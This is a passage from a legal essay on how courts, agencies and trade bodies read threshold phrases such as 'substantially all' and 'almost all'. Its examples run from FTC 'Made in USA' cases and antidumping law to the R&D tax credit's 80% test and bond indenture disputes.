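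The rule on "Made in USA" claims requires that final assembly and all significant processing take place in the United States, and that "all or virtually all" of the ingredients or components come from there (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Companies Get Warning, Not Penalties, for False Made in USA Claims*). According to Morgan Lewis' *Made in USA Claims Face Increased FTC Scrutiny* (2026), this allows at most negligible foreign content.

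The FTC has no fixed percentage for what is negligible. It looks at where final assembly happens, how much of the manufacturing cost is American, and how far removed the foreign content is from the finished product. Under its guidance, the maker of a barbecue grill with imported knobs and tubing can call the grill "Made in USA", because those parts cost little and don't matter much. But the maker of a table lamp with an imported base can't, even if the base is a small part of the cost, because it is a significant part of the lamp. A product therefore has to pass both a quantitative test and a qualitative one.

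In April 2026 the FTC announced settlements with three companies. One of them, TouchTunes, sold electronic dartboards that it assembled in the United States from parts including foreign computer chips, cameras and flatscreen monitors. In its complaint, the FTC stressed that the foreign parts were essential to how the dartboards worked. Its announcement did not say what share of the dartboards' cost was foreign, which suggests that the function of the parts mattered more to its case. TouchTunes agreed to pay $625,000 toward consumer refunds, the largest sum so far in a case under the 2021 rule. Because the company settled, no judge decided whether the FTC was right.

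The other two cases show little about where "virtually all" begins, because neither company would have met even a much looser standard. Oak Street, a bootmaker, advertised its shoes as "More than Made in USA", but according to the FTC it got the top part of some shoes from the Dominican Republic and outsoles from Brazil. Americana Liberty sold flag displays as American-made, but the FTC alleged that several products came entirely from China.

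The FTC's history offers a rare direct comparison of two of these phrases. In May 1997 the agency proposed relaxing its standard from "all or virtually all" to "substantially all". A company would have been safe under the proposal if American costs made up 75% of the cost of making the product and the last major step of production took place in the United States. Many consumers, unions and members of Congress objected, and in December the FTC kept the stricter wording. Everyone involved evidently thought that "virtually all" demanded more than "substantially all". But they also knew about the 75% figure, so they may have been objecting to that more than to the wording.

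The rule's purpose also supports a strict reading. The FTC wants to stop labels from misleading shoppers, and many shoppers would expect a product labeled "Made in USA" to contain almost nothing foreign. A strict reading also does fairly little harm to an honest manufacturer, because a company that falls short can still sell the product and advertise it as "Made in USA with imported parts". By contrast, a company that fails a "substantially all" test in tax law may owe millions of dollars.

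California's labeling law lets a manufacturer use a "Made in USA" label if foreign parts make up no more than 5% of the product's wholesale value, or 10% if the manufacturer can't get the parts in the United States. Those figures don't bind the FTC, but they are a reasonable guide to what a legislature might consider negligible. They measure only cost, so California's law could allow a cheap but essential foreign part that would concern the FTC.

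A more absolute claim leaves even less room for foreign content. Morgan Lewis reports that a California jury awarded $2.36 million to people who bought tea in boxes labeled "Manufactured in the USA 100%". The manufacturer had used imported tea leaves. It could hardly argue that they were a negligible part of the product, since the label ruled out any foreign content and the leaves were most of what buyers were paying for.

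### "All or almost all" of a region's production

"Almost all" appears in the US law on dumping, the sale of goods abroad at less than fair value. The government can add a duty to dumped imports if the U.S. International Trade Commission (USITC) finds that they injure an American industry. The USITC normally looks at the whole national industry or at the producers of "a major proportion" of national output.

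That approach can miss serious harm to producers of heavy goods such as cement, which cost a lot to transport. Dumped cement might ruin the producers in one state without much effect on the national figures. The statute therefore lets the USITC treat a region as having its own industry, but only on certain conditions, two of which use "all or almost all". The region's producers must sell all or almost all of their output within the region, and the imports must injure the producers of all or almost all of the region's output.

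These conditions were strict partly because a duty based on injury to one region used to apply to imports throughout the country. Congress later told the Commerce Department to limit such duties, as far as possible, to the exporters that sell into the region.

The clearest figure is in USITC's *Gray Portland Cement and Cement Clinker from Japan* (2023), where the commissioners treated California as a separate region partly because its cement producers sent 80–85% of their domestic shipments to buyers within the state. The commissioners took the figure from a review that the USITC completed in 2000, because nobody had given them evidence that the pattern had changed. So producers could sell up to a fifth of their domestic shipments elsewhere and still sell "almost all" of them in California. That 80–85% is no more than Easterbrook required for "substantially all" of a pension plan's contributions,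 even though "almost all" sounds stricter.

The share of producers that must suffer injury is less clear. In *Atlantic Sugar, Ltd. v. United States* (1981), Judge Watson of the U.S. Court of International Trade reviewed a finding that Canadian sugar had injured seven refiners in eleven northeastern states. The USITC had relied partly on a loss at Revere, the second-largest refiner, which made about 24% of the region's sales. Corrected data then showed that Revere had made a profit. The commissioners averaged Revere's results with the others' and found that the industry as a whole was still injured.

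Watson rejected this method. He thought the USITC had to decide which refiners were injured and then add up their production, because averaging could conceal a healthy company among several struggling ones. If Revere was healthy, the injured refiners accounted for only 76% of production, and he did not see how that could be "all or almost all". He reasoned that "a major proportion", the phrase in the national test, must mean less than "almost all", and that Congress could easily have used the looser phrase for regions too. But he left the question open in case the agency could find facts to justify a different answer.

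The commissioners never had to defend the 76% figure. USITC's *Sugars and Sirups from Canada*, their response to Watson's order, again found that the imports had injured the producers of all or almost all of the region's sugar. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for trade cases, later criticized Watson's insistence on examining each producer. It also seemed to accept that 75% is not enough when the agency counts producers one by one.

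In *CEMEX, S.A. v. United States* (1992), a Mexican cement company tried to persuade the U.S. Court of International Trade to turn these hints into a rule that imports must injure the producers of at least 80 or 85% of a region's output. It pointed out that the USITC used roughly those figures to decide whether producers sold "all or almost all" of their output in the region, and that the statute put both conditions in the same paragraph.

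Judge Restani refused to set a number. The USITC did not apply even the 80–85% figure automatically, and Restani held that the same phrase can mean different things in two provisions of one paragraph if the provisions have different purposes. Sales can simply be added up, but deciding whether a producer is injured means weighing prices, profits and many other factors.

That reasoning better explains why injury is hard to establish than why the law can't set a threshold. Watson had already described how to apply a threshold, by adding up the output of the injured producers. In *CEMEX* the choice of number probably made little difference, because the commissioners had not found that any significant group of producers was unharmed. One commissioner reasoned that cheap imports would hurt all producers because their cement is much the same. Another described a "ripple effect", in which producers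 who lose sales to imports ship their cement to neighboring areas and take sales from producers there.

The same statute also requires "a concentration" of dumped imports in the region. The USITC has usually wanted at least 80% of the dumped imports to enter the region, about the same share it has looked for when applying "all or almost all" to sales, though a reader might expect "concentration" to require much less. In *Texas Crushed Stone Co. v. United States* (1994), the Federal Circuit upheld a decision that 54–60% of Mexican limestone imports was too little for southeast Texas. The court noted that the agency had once accepted 43% in a case about Korean nails, and found that it had never adopted a fixed cutoff. It deferred to the agency's reading because the statute was ambiguous. *Loper Bright* has since ended that kind of deference, so a court might now be less willing to accept such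 a wide range.

There may soon be another ruling on "almost all". Florida strawberry growers allege that cheap winter imports from Mexico have injured both their region and the national industry. Their lawyer calls regional cases "very rare" in The Packer's *Florida Strawberry Growers Win Preliminary Commerce Ruling on Mexican Imports*. The USITC looked at the national market in its preliminary decision in February 2026, but the growers planned to make more of the regional argument in the final phase, according to FreshFruitPortal's *Winter strawberry antidumping case continues after big February win for US producers* (2026). If the commissioners find injury to the national industry, though, they won't need to decide how many of Florida's producers have suffered.

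### "Substantially all the trade" in world trade law

International trade lawyers have argued about "substantially all" for decades without agreeing on a number. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must normally offer every other member the same tariffs. Countries that form a customs union can give each other better terms, but only if they remove barriers on "substantially all the trade" between them. They must also apply "substantially the same" duties and trade rules to countries outside the union.

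The leading case arose from Turkey's customs union with the European Communities, the forerunner of the European Union. According to the WTO report on the dispute, Turkey introduced limits in January 1996 on imports of 19 categories of textiles and clothing from India, to match the Communities' policy. When India complained, Turkey replied that without these limits the Communities would have excluded Turkish textiles from the free-trade arrangement to stop Indian goods from reaching them through Turkey. Textiles made up about 40% of Turkey's exports to the Communities, so the union might then have failed to cover substantially all the trade.

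In 1999 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against Turkey, reasoning that it did not need to restrict Indian textiles because officials could have used certificates of origin to tell them from Turkish ones. The Appellate Body noted that WTO members had never agreed on what "substantially all the trade" means. It read the phrase as less than all the trade but considerably more than some of it.

Nearly every proposed threshold, including 60% and 95%, fits between those limits. The Appellate Body never had to decide whether a customs union that left out 40% of one member's exports would qualify, because it found that Turkey could have avoided that outcome. It read "substantially the same" more strictly, as requiring something close to sameness, and rejected a standard under which members' policies only had to be comparable. That makes it harder to argue that "substantially" is always a weak word.

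Governments still disagree about both the number and what to count. In 1957 the founding members of the European Economic Community proposed 80% of the volume of trade. In the 1990s Australia proposed 95% of tariff lines, the categories of goods in a customs schedule. The two measures can give very different results. For example, a very high tariff on beef may stop the beef trade, and leaving beef out of an agreement would then lower the share of tariff lines covered but not the share of existing trade. Some governments would also add a qualitative test, under which an agreement can't leave out a major sector such as agriculture, whatever the percentage.

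The reach of the 1999 ruling is also uncertain. The Appellate Body was interpreting the rule on customs unions, but most agreements create free-trade areas, whose members keep their own tariffs on imports from non-members. The rule on free-trade areas uses almost the same words for the same purpose, so the same reading probably applies there too.

### Approximation in patents

Patent lawyers use "substantially" and "essentially" for much the same reason as legislators. A patent's claims define what others may not make without permission. If a claim covered only a perfectly pure drug, a rival could avoid it by leaving in a trace of something else.

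In *Aventis Pharma Deutschland GmbH v. Lupin* (2006), a federal trial court interpreted a patent on ramipril, a blood pressure drug. The claim required the drug to be "substantially free of other isomers", which are versions of the molecule with the same atoms in a different arrangement. The court read this as largely, but not necessarily 100%, free of them, and ruled that the phrase was clear enough to enforce.

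The patent attorneys Phillips Ormonde Fitzpatrick report that an Australian judge, Justice Burley, gave "essentially" a similar meaning in a drug patent, reading it as "mostly", but not exclusively. The parties also disagreed about whether the word "about" raised a limit of 90% to 94.5% or only allowed for rounding, up to 90.49%.

The Federal Circuit had to interpret "about" in a patent on washing food with a sanitizer at "about 30 ppm" (parts per million). According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Lessons from Enviro Tech Chemical Services, Inc. v. Safe Foods Corp*, the judges said such a word avoids a strict numerical boundary. A court must determine its meaning from the patent's description of the invention and from what the applicant told the patent office. A chemist can at least measure the concentration, so the only dispute is over how far from 30 it can be.

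American patent law uses "essentially" differently, in the standard phrase "consisting essentially of". A claim to a mixture "consisting essentially of" three ingredients also covers mixtures that contain others, as long as the additions don't materially change the basic and novel properties of the invention. The test is purely qualitative, so a trace of a powerful additive may put a product outside the claim when a large amount of filler might not. The law on this phrase is probably the most developed American law on the word "essentially".

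The phrase works only if a court can identify the properties that matter. In *HZNP Medicines v. Actavis* (2019), the patent covered a liquid medicine for knee arthritis, and one of its basic properties was a better drying time. The patent described two ways to measure drying that gave inconsistent results. The Federal Circuit held the claims invalid because a competitor could not tell which additions would change that property.

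A lawyer who wanted a court to ask whether the missing part mattered could cite these patent cases as evidence that "essentially" can refer to a thing's essence as well as its size. But the cases don't show that "essentially all" has this qualitative meaning in a statute, because "essentially" qualifies "all" in that phrase, whereas in "consisting essentially of" it describes what a mixture is made of.

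### The adverb or the purpose?

If the adverb determined the threshold, rules with the same adverb should require similar shares. They don't:

| Phrase | Rule | How much is enough |
|---|---|---|
| "Substantially all" | Restrictions on mental-health benefits | Two-thirds |
| "All or almost all" | California cement producers' sales within the state | 80–85% |
| "Substantially all" | Trucking companies' pension contributions | 85% |
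| "Substantially all" | Industrial development bonds, before 1986 | 90% |
| "All or virtually all" | "Made in USA" claims | All but a negligible part |
| "All or substantially all" | Drugs in six classes that Medicare insurers must cover | Every drug, with listed exceptions |

"Substantially all" appears at both ends of the table, so the aims of the rules explain the spread better than the wording does. A regional cement market can be separate enough to investigate on its own even if some cement leaves it, so 80% is a sensible share. Medicare's officials had to be stricter because some patients depend on a single drug. Restani's reasoning in *CEMEX* also supports explaining the spread by the rules' aims.

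"Virtually all" and "almost all" each come from one area of law, so we can't use the table to separate the effect of the word from the effect of the subject. It is also easy to find a purpose that fits a threshold once we know which one an agency chose. If the departments had set the mental-health threshold at 90%, we could have explained that just as easily, as a way to protect patients.

The choice of words matters more when lawmakers have considered two phrases for the same rule. In 1997, the FTC's critics preferred "virtually all" to "substantially all". Watson relied on the contrast between "almost all" and "a major proportion", much as Easterbrook later did with "substantially all" and "majority". Each contrast helped to exclude a looser reading but did not set an exact number.

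A lawyer can argue fairly confidently that "essentially all" means much more than a majority. It is harder to show that the phrase generally requires more than "substantially all", because no court seems to have held that and judges often treat "essentially" and "substantially" as synonyms. This second argument would be stronger if one statute used both phrases, since courts usually presume that legislators who change their words mean to change the meaning. It would be stronger still if the legislature had considered "substantially all" and rejected it as too loose.

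## A percentage of what, measured how, and proved by whom?

A fixed percentage settles how much is enough, but people can still disagree about what to count. One condition of the federal tax credit for research, for example, is that "substantially all" of a project's research activities must be elements of a "process of experimentation", and a Treasury regulation sets the threshold at 80%. The Seventh Circuit had read the phrase as 85% in the truck drivers' pension case, but in *Little Sandy Coal Co. Inc. v. Commissioner* (2023) it did not have to choose a number. The court spent most of its opinion on which activities belonged in the fraction, and it ruled against the company without determining the company's percentage.

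### Building the fraction

The basic credit is 20% of what a company spends on qualifying research above a base amount. Congress added the experimentation requirement because companies had been claiming the credit for "virtually any expenses relating to product development", according to the Senate report quoted in the US Tax Court's *Little Sandy Coal Co. Inc. v. Commissioner* (2021), the first ruling in the same dispute.

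eCFR's *Qualified research for expenditures paid or incurred in taxable years* applies the 80% test separately to each product, process or piece of software that a company develops. The denominator is the research on that product, minus activities that the statute excludes, including market research, routine quality control, and adapting an existing product to one customer's needs. Work counts as research only if it is meant to find information that would remove uncertainty about how to develop or improve the product, or about its design. The Seventh Circuit distinguished this from the uncertainty in any building job, such as whether a weld will hold.

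The numerator is the part of that research done in a process of experimentation. The company has to identify an uncertainty, identify at least one alternative that might resolve it, and evaluate the alternatives, for example through modeling or systematic trial and error. An engineer's research doesn't count if it settles a design question just by asking a supplier for specifications.

A company can measure both parts by cost or on another reasonable basis that it applies consistently. If it uses cost, it counts wages but not materials, because the test concerns activities.

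In one of the regulation's examples, a carmaker lowers the hood of a car and has to redesign the airflow beneath it. Testing alternative designs makes up 85% of the work. Because that exceeds the 80% threshold, the other 15% also qualifies even though it involves no experimentation, provided that it is research and the statute doesn't exclude it. At 79%, the project as a whole would not have qualified.

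### Why 87% was not enough

Little Sandy Coal owned a shipyard in southern Indiana and claimed a credit of about $1.14 million for eleven vessels, each of a kind the yard had never built. The company and the IRS agreed to let two vessels represent the rest. One was a tanker barge adapted from an earlier barge, the Penn 80. The other was the yard's first dry dock, a floating structure that sinks partway to let a ship in and lifts it out of the water for repairs.

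A technician at the yard analyzed the production workers' time records and estimated that they had spent 87% of their time on the tanker working on items that differed from the Penn 80. The company argued that this put the tanker well above 80%. It claimed 100% for the dry dock because every part was new to the yard.

Both courts rejected these figures. The regulation measures activities, and the newness of a part is a fact about the product. A new part may start with an uncertain design, but engineers can often settle the design without an experiment. The US Tax Court added that the amount of experimentation doesn't depend on a part's size. The company said the hull made up 90% of the tanker, but a small, complicated part might need more testing than a large, simple one. The company needed to show a share of research, but the 87% was a share of building time and left out the engineers and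 managers.

The company had some precedent for its approach. In *Trinity Industries* (2010), a federal trial judge in Texas allowed another shipbuilder the credit for two vessels after describing what was new about them, and declined to go through the expenses line by line. The Seventh Circuit called this use of novelty a "shortcut" around the 80% calculation. The shortcut is tempting because it's easy to see that a ship is new, while working out how hundreds of employees spent their time is slow even when the records exist.

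### Does building a prototype count as experimenting?

The company's better argument was that both vessels were "pilot models", which the regulations define as versions of a product made to resolve uncertainty about it. If the company was right, building the vessels was research, and the production workers' wages belonged in the denominator. For the tanker, those wages were $2,505,491. The courts disagreed about whether such wages could also go in the numerator.

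The US Tax Court thought they could not. The statute distinguishes people who engage in research from people who directly support it, and the judge reasoned that a worker who makes a part for someone else to test is only supporting the experiment. On that view, the tanker could not have passed. The company had claimed $609,276 in wages for engineers, managers and other staff outside production, across all eleven vessels. Even if those staff had spent all of that time experimenting on the tanker, the share would have been 19.6% ($609,276 out of $3,114,767).

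The Seventh Circuit held that this was a mistake. The distinction between doing research and supporting it comes from the part of the statute that determines which expenses earn the credit, and the judges found nothing like it in the part that defines qualifying research. They also relied on an example in the regulation in which a food company makes and tests several blades for shredding its product more finely. The regulation treats both the making and the testing as experimentation. They added that under the lower court's rule, a company would be less likely to pass if its prototype cost more to build. For example, a maker of plastic forks might qualify easily while a carmaker doing equally careful experiments would not.

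This last argument is persuasive, but the appeals court's rule has the opposite problem. If the cost of building a prototype counts in the numerator, a company with an expensive prototype can pass even if its engineers did little else that counts as experimentation. The judges limited this by requiring the company to use the prototype to evaluate alternatives by the scientific method. In *Taxpayer-Favorable Research Tax Credit Opinion Issued in Little Sandy Coal Case* (2023), lawyers at the firm Sidley treated the court's analysis as more important than the IRS's victory and considered important parts of it favorable to taxpayers.

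### Why the company still lost

Little Sandy Coal could now count the production workers' wages in the numerator, but only if it proved that the yard had built the vessels as part of an experiment. For the tanker, it relied on a survey of how much water the finished vessel displaced, which indicates how much cargo it can carry. The Seventh Circuit thought this was closer to quality control, because shipbuilding contracts commonly specify displacement and nobody at the yard was using the survey to compare designs. One of the yard's staff had testified that they had to feel "pretty comfortable with a design" before they cut steel. The customer carried out the full test of lowering and raising the dry dock after taking delivery.

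The yard had almost certainly done some experimenting. Its engineers revised the dry dock's outer side plate five times and had to redesign the tanker's towing bridle. But the engineers and managers hadn't recorded their hours by vessel. The company estimated that the lead engineer spent 60% of his time on qualifying research, although he also negotiated contracts, dealt with customers and managed the payroll. As evidence of one owner's work, the company offered thirteen emails that other people had copied to him, nine of them from outside the tax year.

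A company that claims a tax credit has to prove that it qualifies. This company lost in the US Tax Court because it gave the judge no grounds to conclude that the share was 80% or more. The judge said he did not need to find that the share was below 80%. Because the two vessels represented the other nine, the company lost the credit for all eleven.

The same thing can happen under any rule that depends on a share. If nobody has measured the denominator, whoever has to prove the share loses, whether it is really 50% or 95%. Here the taxpayer had to prove it. If the law had instead required the IRS to prove that the share was below 80%, the gaps in the yard's records would have hurt the IRS, at least on the appeals court's view of what to count. The burden of proof can therefore matter more than the exact threshold. Lowering the threshold from 80% to 70% would not have helped Little Sandy Coal,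 because the company couldn't prove 70% either.

### One project, five percentages

Suppose a company develops a new burner for its coffee roasters, and its employees do the following work:

| Work | Wages | Hours | What kind of work it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers model and test several designs | $50,000 | 500 | Experimentation |
| Machinists build trial burners for the tests | $30,000 | 1,000 | Building pilot models |
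| An assistant settles other design questions by asking suppliers for specifications | $10,000 | 500 | Research without experimentation |
| Inspectors check the finished burners for faults | $20,000 | 800 | Quality control, which the statute excludes |

Whether this project passes depends on how the company builds the fraction:

| Method | Numerator | Denominator | Share | Passes at 80%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
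| Wages, machinists in both parts | $80,000 | $90,000 | 89% | Yes |
| Wages, machinists in the denominator only | $50,000 | $90,000 | 56% | No |
| Wages, machinists in neither part | $50,000 | $60,000 | 83% | Yes |
| Wages, machinists in both parts and inspectors in the denominator | $80,000 | $110,000 | 73% | No |
| Hours, machinists in both parts | 1,500 | 2,000 | 75% | No |

The first method is the Seventh Circuit's, and the court rejected the second. The National Association of Manufacturers, a trade group, had suggested the third. The fourth is an error because the inspectors' work is quality control, but an IRS auditor and a company might well disagree about whether a particular test was an inspection or an experiment.

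The first and last methods classify every activity the same way but give different answers, because the assistant earns much less per hour than the engineers. The regulation allows either measure if the company applies it consistently. Strine faced much the same choice in *Hollinger*, where revenue, cash flow and the bids each gave a different share. In practice, the available records often determine the measure. The Tax Court used wages for the shipyard because it had no other way to measure what the engineers and managers did.

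### Retesting a smaller part

A project that fails the tests as a whole can still earn part of the credit. Under the "shrinking-back" rule in the eCFR, the company applies the tests again to the most significant part of the product, then to smaller parts, until one passes or the remaining part can't be divided further. For example, a company that develops a new carburetor and modifies a motorcycle engine to fit it starts with the whole engine. If the engine fails the tests, the company can apply them to the carburetor alone.

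Suppose the coffee company had claimed the credit for an entire new roaster, and had also spent $60,000 in wages on research into the controls without running any experiments. Under the Seventh Circuit's method, experimentation would account for $80,000 of the $150,000 in wages, or 53%, and the roaster would fail. The burner alone would still pass at 89%, so the company could claim the credit for research on the burner but not on the controls. The IRS can't use the same rule to remove weak parts from a project that passes as a whole.

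Narrowing a claim from a whole product to one part changes the denominator, so a company needs records that separate the parts. Little Sandy Coal's records were not detailed enough. Both courts accepted that work on some parts of the vessels, such as the tanker's towing bridle, might have qualified, but the company had claimed whole vessels and left the judges no way to isolate the parts. The Seventh Circuit wrote that the company "swung for the fences and missed" and advised others to document their research on components.

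In the US Tax Court's *Phoenix Design Group, Inc* (2024), an engineering firm did have time sheets. It designed heating, electrical and plumbing systems for hospitals and laboratories, and it proposed to divide its projects by engineering discipline, by design phase or by employee. The judge accepted only the division by discipline, which matched actual parts of a building's systems, such as the electrical system. The engineers worked on several systems in each design phase, one engineer might work on several parts, and several engineers might work on the same part. If the firm could have divided its work any way it liked, it could have picked the slice with the highest share of experimentation.

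The time sheets didn't help the firm show what work was done within a discipline. One mechanical engineer had recorded his time only as "HVAC" (heating, ventilation and air conditioning), and the judge couldn't connect such entries to the problems that witnesses described. Better time sheets might not have saved the claim, because the judge also found no evidence that the engineers had experimented on any component. They had mostly relied on calculations and their own expertise to choose a design.

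### When does a company need time records?

A family-owned poultry business had more success without time logs in the US Tax Court's *Gary C. George & Robin George* (2026). The business claimed the credit for seven sets of trials on chickens, including a 2012 trial of two treatments used together against an intestinal disease. The IRS objected that the company hadn't shown how many hours its employees spent on that trial. The company answered that every research activity in the trial was part of the experiment, so the numerator and the denominator were the same. The judge agreed after considering testimony and records from the time, and wrote that the court had previously applied the test "without the mathematical precision that contemporaneous time logs would provide".

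The judge distinguished the shipyard's case because Little Sandy Coal had tried to use newness as proof of experimentation. That explanation is incomplete, because the shipyard also lost for lack of information about how its staff spent their time. The nature of the work explains the difference better. Nobody could tell whether the treatments worked on commercial farms until the chickens reached full weight, so raising the chickens was part of the test. The shipyard had settled most of the tanker's design before building it, and its lead engineer plainly did many things besides research. A company can do without time logs if everything in the denominator is clearly also in the numerator, but it needs a way to measure the share if that might be 75% or 85%.

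The poultry company also had to prove how much it had spent on each trial. According to Taft's *R&D Tax Credits*, companies without full records have traditionally relied on the Cohan rule, which lets a court accept a reasonable estimate. The Seventh Circuit had allowed such estimates only for the amount spent, and only after a company has proved that its research qualifies. Even then, a judge needs some evidence for the estimate. The US Tax Court cited *Moore v. Commissioner*, in which the trial judge had no basis for estimating how much of an employee's work on three products was research. The Seventh Circuit affirmed *Moore* in 2024.

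How much the judge allowed the poultry company to claim depended on its records. For the 2012 trial, he could identify the chickens from their feed recipes and allowed about $5.1 million of expenses. He also accepted that a trial of the probiotic Floramax had been a real experiment, but he allowed nothing for it because no reliable evidence showed which flocks had received it, and he refused to "wing it with an estimate". For a vaccine trial, the company claimed expenses for chickens raised under 133 contracts with farmers, and he accepted six of those contracts.

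Lawyers and accountants took different lessons from the decision. Tax Controversy 360's *Pilot models at scale* welcomed it because IRS auditors had increasingly demanded highly detailed records to prove the 80%. KPMG (2026) read it as a reminder that records made at the time matter most. Each is right about part of the opinion, since the company did not need time logs to prove the share but did need records to prove the amount.

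Missing records from earlier years also reduced the company's credit. It had chosen a method that gives a credit of 14% of research spending above a base that depends on spending in the previous three years. Companies without qualifying research in those years get only 6% of current spending. KPMG reports that the judge would not accept estimates of the earlier spending without a sufficient factual basis, so the company received a lower rate even on the research it had proved.

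## Can the threshold be avoided by splitting things up or holding something back?

A company that claims a research credit may divide its work into smaller parts so that one of them passes the 80% test. A company that wants to stay below a threshold can also divide things up, by selling its assets in several deals, or it can make a single deal and hold a little back. Suppose the town's ordinance still bars a bookshop from selling "substantially all of its stock" to one buyer, and the shop has 1,000 identical books. It sells 250 of them to the same dealer every Monday for four weeks. 250 books are not substantially all of 1,000, but by the fourth Monday the dealer has bought all of them. If the shop instead sells the dealer 980 books in a single sale, the dispute is about whether the 20 it kept matter.

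Delaware's legislature added "substantially all" to Section 271 to prevent this kind of evasion, and the phrase mostly resolves the question about the 20 books. But it doesn't specify whether a judge should add up the Monday sales. It also doesn't specify what to measure each sale against, and the fourth sale is 25% of the stock the shop started with but 100% of what it had left that morning.

### Who takes over a company's bonds?

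Much of the law on splitting comes from disputes over bonds. A company that sells bonds makes its promises to the bondholders in an indenture, which a bank enforces as their trustee. The bondholders expect the company's businesses to earn the money to repay them, sometimes over thirty years. Nearly all indentures therefore contain a successor obligor clause, which lets the company transfer "all or substantially all" of its assets only if the recipient takes over the debt. The original company is then usually released from the debt, but it still owes the money if it sells only a smaller part of its assets.

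The clause therefore restricts the borrower but can also release it from its debts. Bondholders may argue that a company has transferred substantially all of its assets or that it has not, depending on which of these effects matters in the case.

### The last buyer in a liquidation

In March 1979, the stockholders of UV Industries approved a plan to sell the whole company within twelve months and share out the proceeds. UV sold its businesses to three buyers:

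| Part of UV | Share of total assets (book value) | Share of 1978 revenue | Share of 1978 operating profit | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical equipment | 44% | 60% | 81% | Reliance Electric, March 1979 |
| Oil and gas | 5% | 2% | 6% | Tenneco, October 1979 |
| Brass, copper and mining | 34% | 38% | 13% | Sharon Steel, November 1979 |
| Cash and other liquid assets | 17% | None | None | Sharon Steel, November 1979 |

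After the first sale, UV announced that it would pay its stockholders $18 a share. By November, it still had its brass and mining businesses and $322 million in cash, some of it from the earlier sales. Sharon Steel bought all of this and agreed to take over UV's debts. UV then announced that it owed the bondholders nothing more. The trustees refused to accept Sharon as the new borrower and demanded repayment.

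Sharon argued that it had bought "all" of UV's assets because it bought everything UV owned on the day of the sale. In *Sharon Steel Corporation v. the Chase Manhattan Bank, N.A.*, Winter (1982) ruled for the bondholders, writing for the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court. He compared what Sharon received with what UV had owned when its stockholders approved the plan. Sharon had received 51% of those assets, which had produced 38% of UV's revenue and 13% of its operating profit. He didn't think the case was close, so he saw no need to choose a measure or a minimum percentage. UV had to repay the bonds, with the premium its contracts required for early repayment.

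Winter gave two reasons for rejecting Sharon's literal reading. One was that the reading was self-defeating: if cash from the earlier sales counted as an asset, then so did the cash Sharon paid, and UV still had all its assets after the last sale. This argument proves too much, because it implies that no company could ever sell all its assets for cash, since it would always hold the proceeds. Sharon could have replied that the clause concerns the assets a company has just before a sale.

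Winter's argument from the purpose of the clause is much better. On Sharon's reading, a company could sell its businesses one at a time, pay the proceeds to its stockholders, and then sell whatever was left to someone willing to take on the debt. In the extreme case, the last buyer would only be exchanging cash for cash, and the bondholders would be left with a claim against a stranger that owned none of the original businesses. Sharon's deal did not go that far, but by Winter's calculation 23% of the price was cash paid for cash. He saw little point in such deals except to let someone profit from the low interest on old bonds. The bondholders' reading did much less harm to UV than Sharon's did to them, because UV could still sell anything it liked as long as it repaid them.

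Sharon objected that the clause couldn't be meant to protect lenders, since it would let UV sell everything to a buyer already deep in debt. Winter answered that UV's stockholders would be wary of such a buyer and would probably insist on cash. Even if the sale went ahead, the original businesses would still be there to support the debt.

In its 1988 ruling on the hardware and plumbing company, the IRS counted the cash from an earlier sale, but Winter left out the cash from selling UV's electrical and oil businesses. The difference makes sense because bondholders rely on particular businesses to earn money, and cash is easier to pay out than a business is.

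Winter's rule doesn't cover sales made before the directors plan to liquidate. Sharon imagined that UV had sold the same businesses in the ordinary course of trade, paid shareholders the same $18 a share, and only later decided to sell the rest. Winter agreed that this would be different, because directors who aren't planning to liquidate sell a business when they expect the sale to strengthen the company. A company in liquidation may have to sell quickly and cheaply, as UV did when tax rules gave it twelve months. But the bondholders would end up with the same weakened borrower in both cases, and whether they had a remedy would depend on what the directors intended.

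### Four transactions in seven years

Liberty Media faced the opposite claim. Between 2004 and 2009, it moved three groups of businesses into new companies and distributed those companies' shares to its own stockholders, so the businesses no longer supported Liberty's bonds. When Liberty proposed a fourth transaction in 2010, with about $4.2 billion of the bonds still outstanding, a bondholder's lawyer wrote that the company had been removing substantially all of its assets in stages. Liberty asked the Delaware Court of Chancery to declare that the fourth transaction complied with the bonds' indenture.

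| Businesses | Date | Book value | Share of Liberty's assets in March 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| International cable | Completed June 2004 | $11.8 billion | 19% |
| Discovery | Completed June 2005 | $5.8 billion | 10% |
| DirecTV and other entertainment | Completed November 2009 | $14.2 billion | 23% |
| Starz, the Atlanta Braves and others | Proposed June 2010 | $9.1 billion | 15% |

The trustee, Bank of New York Mellon, conceded that 15% was not substantially all. But the four shares add up to 67%, almost the same as the 68% that was enough in *Thorpe*. The sum is only a rough guide, because the shares compare assets from several years with the total for 2004. For instance, Liberty agreed to acquire its first stake in DirecTV in late 2006, so the 2004 total did not include that stake.

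Laster (2011), in *Liberty Media Corp v. The Bank of New York Mellon Trust Company*, refused to add the transactions together. He applied three versions of the test from the step-transaction doctrine, under which a court may treat several linked transactions as one. The doctrine is familiar from tax law, where the Board of Tax Appeals did something similar in 1931 when it disregarded Arctic Ice's transfer and immediate return of its receivables.

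The binding-commitment test is the strictest, because it combines transactions only if the company had already bound itself to the later steps when it took the first. No contract connected any of Liberty's four transactions, so they failed the test. UV's sales would probably have failed too, since UV had not yet found a buyer for its other businesses when it sold the electrical one. A company can easily avoid this test by signing the later contracts after the first step.

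The interdependence test is whether one step would have been pointless without the others. Laster found that each of Liberty's transactions made sense on its own. The international cable business needed to borrow heavily to grow. If Liberty had kept it and made the same later deals, another $21 billion of liabilities would have ranked ahead of the bonds. Liberty therefore had a good reason to separate the business in 2004, whether or not it ever parted with Discovery or DirecTV.

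Under the end-result test, a court combines transactions that a company arranged from the start as parts of one plan to reach a particular result. This test best fits *Sharon Steel*, because UV had decided to liquidate before it knew who would buy most of its businesses. It was also the trustee's best chance, because Malone had called the cable transaction "the first shoe to drop", and Liberty had announced in its 2004 letter to shareholders a strategy of "disaggregating businesses by distributing them to our shareholders".

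Laster still found no plan with a clear beginning or end. Liberty wanted to own businesses it could control, and it usually gave one up after failing to gain control. Its partners in Discovery wouldn't give it a path to control or agree to sell the business or take it public. DirecTV's charter required anyone who wanted more than half the shares to offer to buy them all, and Liberty couldn't finance that during the financial crisis. Without those obstacles, Liberty might have kept both businesses. In Laster's view, the company had applied a consistent business strategy to changing circumstances.

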